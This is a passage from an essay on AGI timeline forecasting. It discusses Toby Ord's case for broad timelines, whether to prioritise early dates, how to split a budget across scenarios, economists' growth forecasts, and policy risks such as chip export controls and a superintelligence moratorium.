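People might not accept a range for AGI as calmly as they accept one for unemployment. Statisticians publish unemployment figures every month and can check how often their ranges contain the truth. AGI will arrive at most once, so a forecaster's range for it expresses her judgement, which readers can test only on other questions. Ranges for AGI are also much wider. In the COVID-19 forecast, the upper limit was about three times the lower one. Seen from 2026, a range from 2030 to 2100 runs from 4 to 74 years away, so its upper limit is more than 18 times the lower one, and it still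 excludes the possibility that AGI never arrives.

The source matters too. BBC readers already trusted the statisticians, rating their trustworthiness above 5 out of 7. A campaigner or the head of an AI company may start with much less trust, and readers may see a wide range from someone they distrust as an excuse prepared in advance.

All of these experiments measured trust just after people had read the forecast, and none measured it again after the forecast had proved wrong, when forecasters would be accused of crying wolf. We can still only guess whether the public would then give a forecaster credit for having stated a range.

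The most useful experiment for advocates would combine the two lines of research. One group would read that experts expect AI to replace most workers by 2030, and another that experts see a 10% chance of this by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2060. Readers might find the second text more believable and no less urgent, or they might take 10% to mean that it won't happen. With about 1,600 people in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in worry of a tenth of a standard deviation. They could survey the same people again in 2031.

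## Preparing when the date is unknown: Toby Ord's broad timelines

Toby Ord (2026), a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, published the essay *Broad Timelines* in March. He argues that nobody has enough evidence to say when AI will transform the world, so people should plan for a wide range of dates instead of siding with "short" or "long" timelines. He considers decisions such as whether to start a doctorate, where a student has to choose yes or no even though a forecaster can give a range of dates for AGI.

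### Why the range should be wide

Ord points out that well-informed people still disagree about timelines. Anyone confident of a narrow range must believe that nearly all the others are wrong, and in a dispute between equals that belief is wrong about half the time. Most serious forecasters also give wide ranges, even those known for early dates. When Ord wrote, Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050.

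Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential terms. It gives a 28% chance that this AI arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A government that prepared only for the most likely term would have about a two-in-three chance of being unprepared.

Ord's median is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. He is forecasting AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that doubles the pace of science and technology. He chose this milestone because it is roughly the deadline for AI safety work to succeed. Readers objected that AI might pass one part of his test years before the other. Ord replied that precise definitions also cause problems. To forecast when AI could do 99% of remote jobs, a forecaster has to consider the last few jobs, which people might reserve for humans for legal reasons, even though those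 jobs have little bearing on when AI becomes dangerous.

Disagreement is a good reason to widen a forecast only if the people who disagree are about equally reliable. Someone who thinks the forecasters expecting slower progress discredited themselves with their benchmark predictions could reasonably give them less weight and keep a narrower range. But the evidence itself also has gaps. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a summary of an interview he gave in July, notes that even a perfect extrapolation of METR's time horizons would not yield a date, because nobody knows what time horizon amounts to AGI. AI also can't learn every skill from checkable answers, as it did mathematics, since learning to run a café that way would require first running 100,000 unprofitable ones.

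A reader asked how to explain broad timelines to friends who don't think in probabilities. Ord suggested telling them that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. That fits his own forecast but overstates how much forecasters agree, since the Forecasting Research Institute's experts put AGI later than 2040.

He also warns officials against two ways of misusing uncertainty. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year might carry on as usual because experts also consider it credible that nothing will happen. Another official might wait for the experts to agree, by which time only crude emergency measures may be left.

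### Projects that take five years

If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the president, the leading companies and the main techniques will probably be much the same as today. By 2035, a financial crash may have ruined some of those companies, China may make its own advanced chips, and unemployment may have changed what voters want. Ord concludes that people should be less willing to compromise their principles to please whoever is in charge now. He also advises them to spend less time on daily AI news and to avoid claims that would discredit them if AI takes longer than expected.

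Broad timelines also mean that people should not rule out slow projects, such as doctorates, new organisations and new fields of research. In 2009 Ord and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income to effective charities and had more than 10,000 members 17 years later. Ord also nearly decided against writing *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity, because he feared that AGI was too close. These examples show that slow projects can succeed, but Ord chose them himself and doesn't say how many others failed.

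Ord estimates that a book takes about five years from the first plan to its main effect on readers. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so a new book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. Under Kokotajlo's forecast, it would keep less than half, because his median was less than five years away. The result depends much more on the chance of an early arrival than on the width of the range, so two people whose ranges both stretch to 2100 could still disagree about whether to write the book.

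Losing half a project's value might not change the decision, though. If a five-year project would do ten times as much good as the best quick alternative, it would still do five times as much after the loss. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

### The case for concentrating on early dates

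One commenter on the essay agreed with much of it but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. They gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. They argued that an early arrival would be more dangerous and that fewer people would be working on it. It would also be easier to plan for, because less would have changed, and people may think more clearly about events that feel close.

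The commenter added that work aimed at early dates usually stays useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at later dates is less often useful if AI comes early. For example, a procedure for shutting down a dangerous AI system might still be valuable in 2035, but a doctoral programme that starts in 2027 will produce no graduates by 2028. This advantage is limited because techniques change, and nine years before Ord's essay there were no large language models to test. Another participant objected that urgency can do harm. AI companies have argued that since powerful AI may come soon, they should reach the frontier first and make it safe, and have then pushed the frontier forward.

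In the Forethought research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), MacAskill and Mia Taylor try to work out when effort has the most effect. They compare worlds in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. To value work that prevents an AI takeover, they multiply the reduction in risk by how good the future would be if humans stayed in control. They estimate that this future would be 30–50% better in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world, mainly because a sudden early transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. They estimate that it would be worse in the 2045 world than in the 2035 world, because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence.

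On these estimates, a researcher who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world would need to reduce it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world to do as much good. MacAskill and Taylor think that experienced researchers and policymakers may well be able to do this. Donors probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in such a short time. Resources can also grow in the meantime. The effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year, and at that rate it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. MacAskill and Taylor think that efforts to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, do the most good if AI is more than ten years away.

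MacAskill and Taylor call the note rough, and it relies on estimates that nobody can check, such as how much worse the future would be under authoritarian influence. But it undermines the assumption that people should prioritize early dates whatever their jobs or skills. The commenter had some sympathy for a similar argument, that much of the work should go into improving the future and that such work does more good if AI takes longer. The commenter was very unsure, though, and accepted neither claim.

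Ord responded most fully to the case for early dates in the July interview. He agreed that work aimed at early dates is more neglected and concrete, but rejected the advice to choose only projects that pay off within a year or two. He told Wiblin (2026) that starting a European alternative to the American AI companies would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away, but might be the most important thing to do if it were ten years away. He wants people to specialise. Those who can achieve something now should carry on, and those with a rare chance to build influence over a decade should take it. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, likewise thinks that staff at the leading AI companies should concentrate on very early dates and high-school students on later ones, even if they all agree on the probabilities.

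### Dividing a budget

Preparing for a less likely date can deserve most of the money. For example, a foundation might think transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving within 3 years, 50% within 10 and 80% within 25. It can fund an emergency plan for dealing with a dangerous AI system, which would be ready in months, or a programme to train safety researchers, which would take several years to produce its first. Each time a project's budget doubles, its benefit rises by the same amount. The table shows that amount, in invented points, depending on when AI arrives.

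| AI arrives | Probability | Emergency plan | Training programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 3 years | 20% | 12 | 0 |
| In 3 to 10 years | 30% | 1 | 2 |
| In 10 to 25 years | 30% | 0 | 4 |
| Later or never | 20% | 0 | 0 |

The emergency plan scores 12 in the first row because an early arrival would be dangerous and few others are preparing for it. Its average value is 0.2 × 12 + 0.3 × 1, or 2.7 points, and the training programme's is 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 4, or 1.8. When benefits grow in this way, the foundation should split its money in proportion to the averages, giving the plan 60% even though AI will probably take more than three years. If the foundation had considered only its median date, ten years away, it would have given the plan at most a third of the money.

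The answer is sensitive to the assumptions. Each row of the next table changes the original example in one respect.

| Change | Emergency plan's share |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| The plan is worth 4 points, not 12, if AI arrives within 3 years | 38% |
| The training programme is worth three times as much | 33% |
| The chance within 3 years is 10%, and the chance in 10 to 25 years is 40% | 41% |
| The plan remains useful, worth 4 points in 3 to 10 years and 2 in 10 to 25 | 70% |

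With the original probabilities, the plan should get more than half the money only if it is worth over 7.5 points in the early case, nearly twice as much as the training programme is ever worth. The commenter would presumably say it is worth that much, and that the last row is closer to the truth. Ord might reply that the best slow projects belong in the third row. Both could make these arguments without changing a timeline, so they could agree about the dates and still disagree about how to spend the money.

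Other people's spending matters too. If everyone else has already put 80% of the total into emergency plans, the next dollar does about 2.7 times as much good in training. Ord suspects that people who work on AI safety may already be spending too much on early dates, while governments spend far too little. Another reader thought that even the safety community neglects early dates, because research on problems other than controlling AI seldom explains how anyone could solve them in time. Delaney suggests analysing how much of the community's effort goes to each timeline, which would help settle this disagreement.

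### What economists expect

A finance ministry is more likely to plan around forecasts of growth and employment than around forecasts of AGI. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked how AI would change the American economy. According to a blog post by Wladawsky-Berger (2026), 69 leading economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public took part between October 2025 and February 2026.

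The typical respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but economic growth of only 2.5% a year. Standard forecasts are 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. An economy growing 2.5% a year doubles in 28 years, compared with 35 at 2.0%, so respondents expected AI to make a noticeable difference without transforming the economy.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario of exceptionally rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. If that happened, experts expected growth of around 4% a year. They also expected the share of adults who have or want a job to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of the fall, or 10 million lost jobs.

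The experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. An advocate who persuaded an economist to expect it ten years earlier might therefore barely change the economist's growth forecast. She may be anchored on past growth rates, or she may have good reasons to think that laws, factories and customers will change slowly even if AI doesn't. Ord gives some support to the second explanation. He compares a newly built superintelligence to a brilliant graduate with no workplace experience, and thinks it might need anything from six months to 20 years to perform senior jobs well.

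A government that plans for the median forecast of 2.5% growth would be unprepared for rapid AI progress, which the economists who supplied that forecast consider about 14% likely. It would have no obvious reason, for example, to design benefits for 10 million displaced workers.

That doesn't show that conventional forecasts cause governments to neglect preparation. The surveyed experts strongly favoured retraining for workers even though they expected growth to stay close to normal. Wladawsky-Berger also quotes an article reporting that economists worry policymakers are "not ready to respond". Politicians have other reasons to delay, since they would pay for preparation before the next election and the benefits might come long after it. Researchers could test the effect of forecasts by randomly giving officials either the median alone or the full range, then comparing the plans they write.

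Interest rates might reflect what people with money at stake expect. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. So does someone who expects AI to kill everyone. If enough people held either belief, long-term interest rates should rise even after allowing for inflation. Low rates would then suggest that investors don't expect AI to transform the world soon.

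But interest rates are a poor guide to whether investors see a small chance of transformation. In the simplest version of the standard economic model, each extra percentage point of expected growth raises the interest rate by about one point. If investors were certain that growth would rise from 2% to 4%, rates would rise by two points. If they gave this only a 14% chance, rates would rise by about 0.3 points, which would be hard to distinguish from the effects of government borrowing or central bank policy. Low rates are therefore evidence that most investors don't believe transformative AI is imminent, though many may still think it might be. Investors may also be wrong, or may not have thought about the question.

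### The costs of preparing for too early a date

People who treat an early date as certain can exhaust themselves before the danger arrives. In an invented example, ten specialists get 20% more done by working evenings and weekends, but a quarter of those remaining leave each year instead of a tenth, and nobody can replace them. After three years, they have done slightly more than a team that kept normal hours (27.8 person-years of normal work, compared with 27.1). After ten years, they have done much less (45, compared with 65).

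Abandoned careers and projects are another drawback. One reader of Ord's essay observed that a college student who throws away a career to stop superintelligence can do so only once. If she leaves university in 2026 and the danger comes in 2036, she may be less useful than if she had finished her degree. Ord thinks people also give too much weight to the regret they would feel if AI made years of their work obsolete. Starting that work may still have been a good decision, just as leaving university for an emergency that never comes may have been a reasonable bet.

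Policy mistakes affect many more people. In an earlier discussion of how to govern AI under different timelines, one participant worried about gambles that appeal only to people who are too sure of an early date. For example, a drastic measure might reduce the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points if AI arrives within three years, but raise it by 4 points otherwise, perhaps by provoking rival countries to race. Someone certain of the early date would expect the 10-point reduction. If the early date has a 20% chance, however, the measure would raise the overall risk by 1.2 points (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10).

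Ord thinks American restrictions on chip exports to China may turn out to be a real example of a policy that helps if transformative AI arrives soon but backfires if it arrives later. They could help the United States keep its lead for a few years, but they also encourage China to build its own chip industry, and by 2035 it would have had 13 years to do so. He says the White House considered this danger when it drafted the restrictions but was focused on shorter timelines. That focus may prove right if transformative AI arrives in 2028.

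Ord supports a moratorium on superintelligence that would last until society found a compelling case for lifting it. He accepts that it might cause a political backlash, or leave many developers just below the limit with growing stocks of computing power, ready to race as soon as the moratorium ended. But it might also become easier to maintain as people got used to it. One version he considers is a ceiling on what AI systems can do. This would depend less on timelines than most policies, because it would start to constrain developers when they approached the ceiling, whether in 2028 or 2040. Governments would still need a reliable way to measure AI's abilities, and Ord says he doesn't yet know where they should set the limit.
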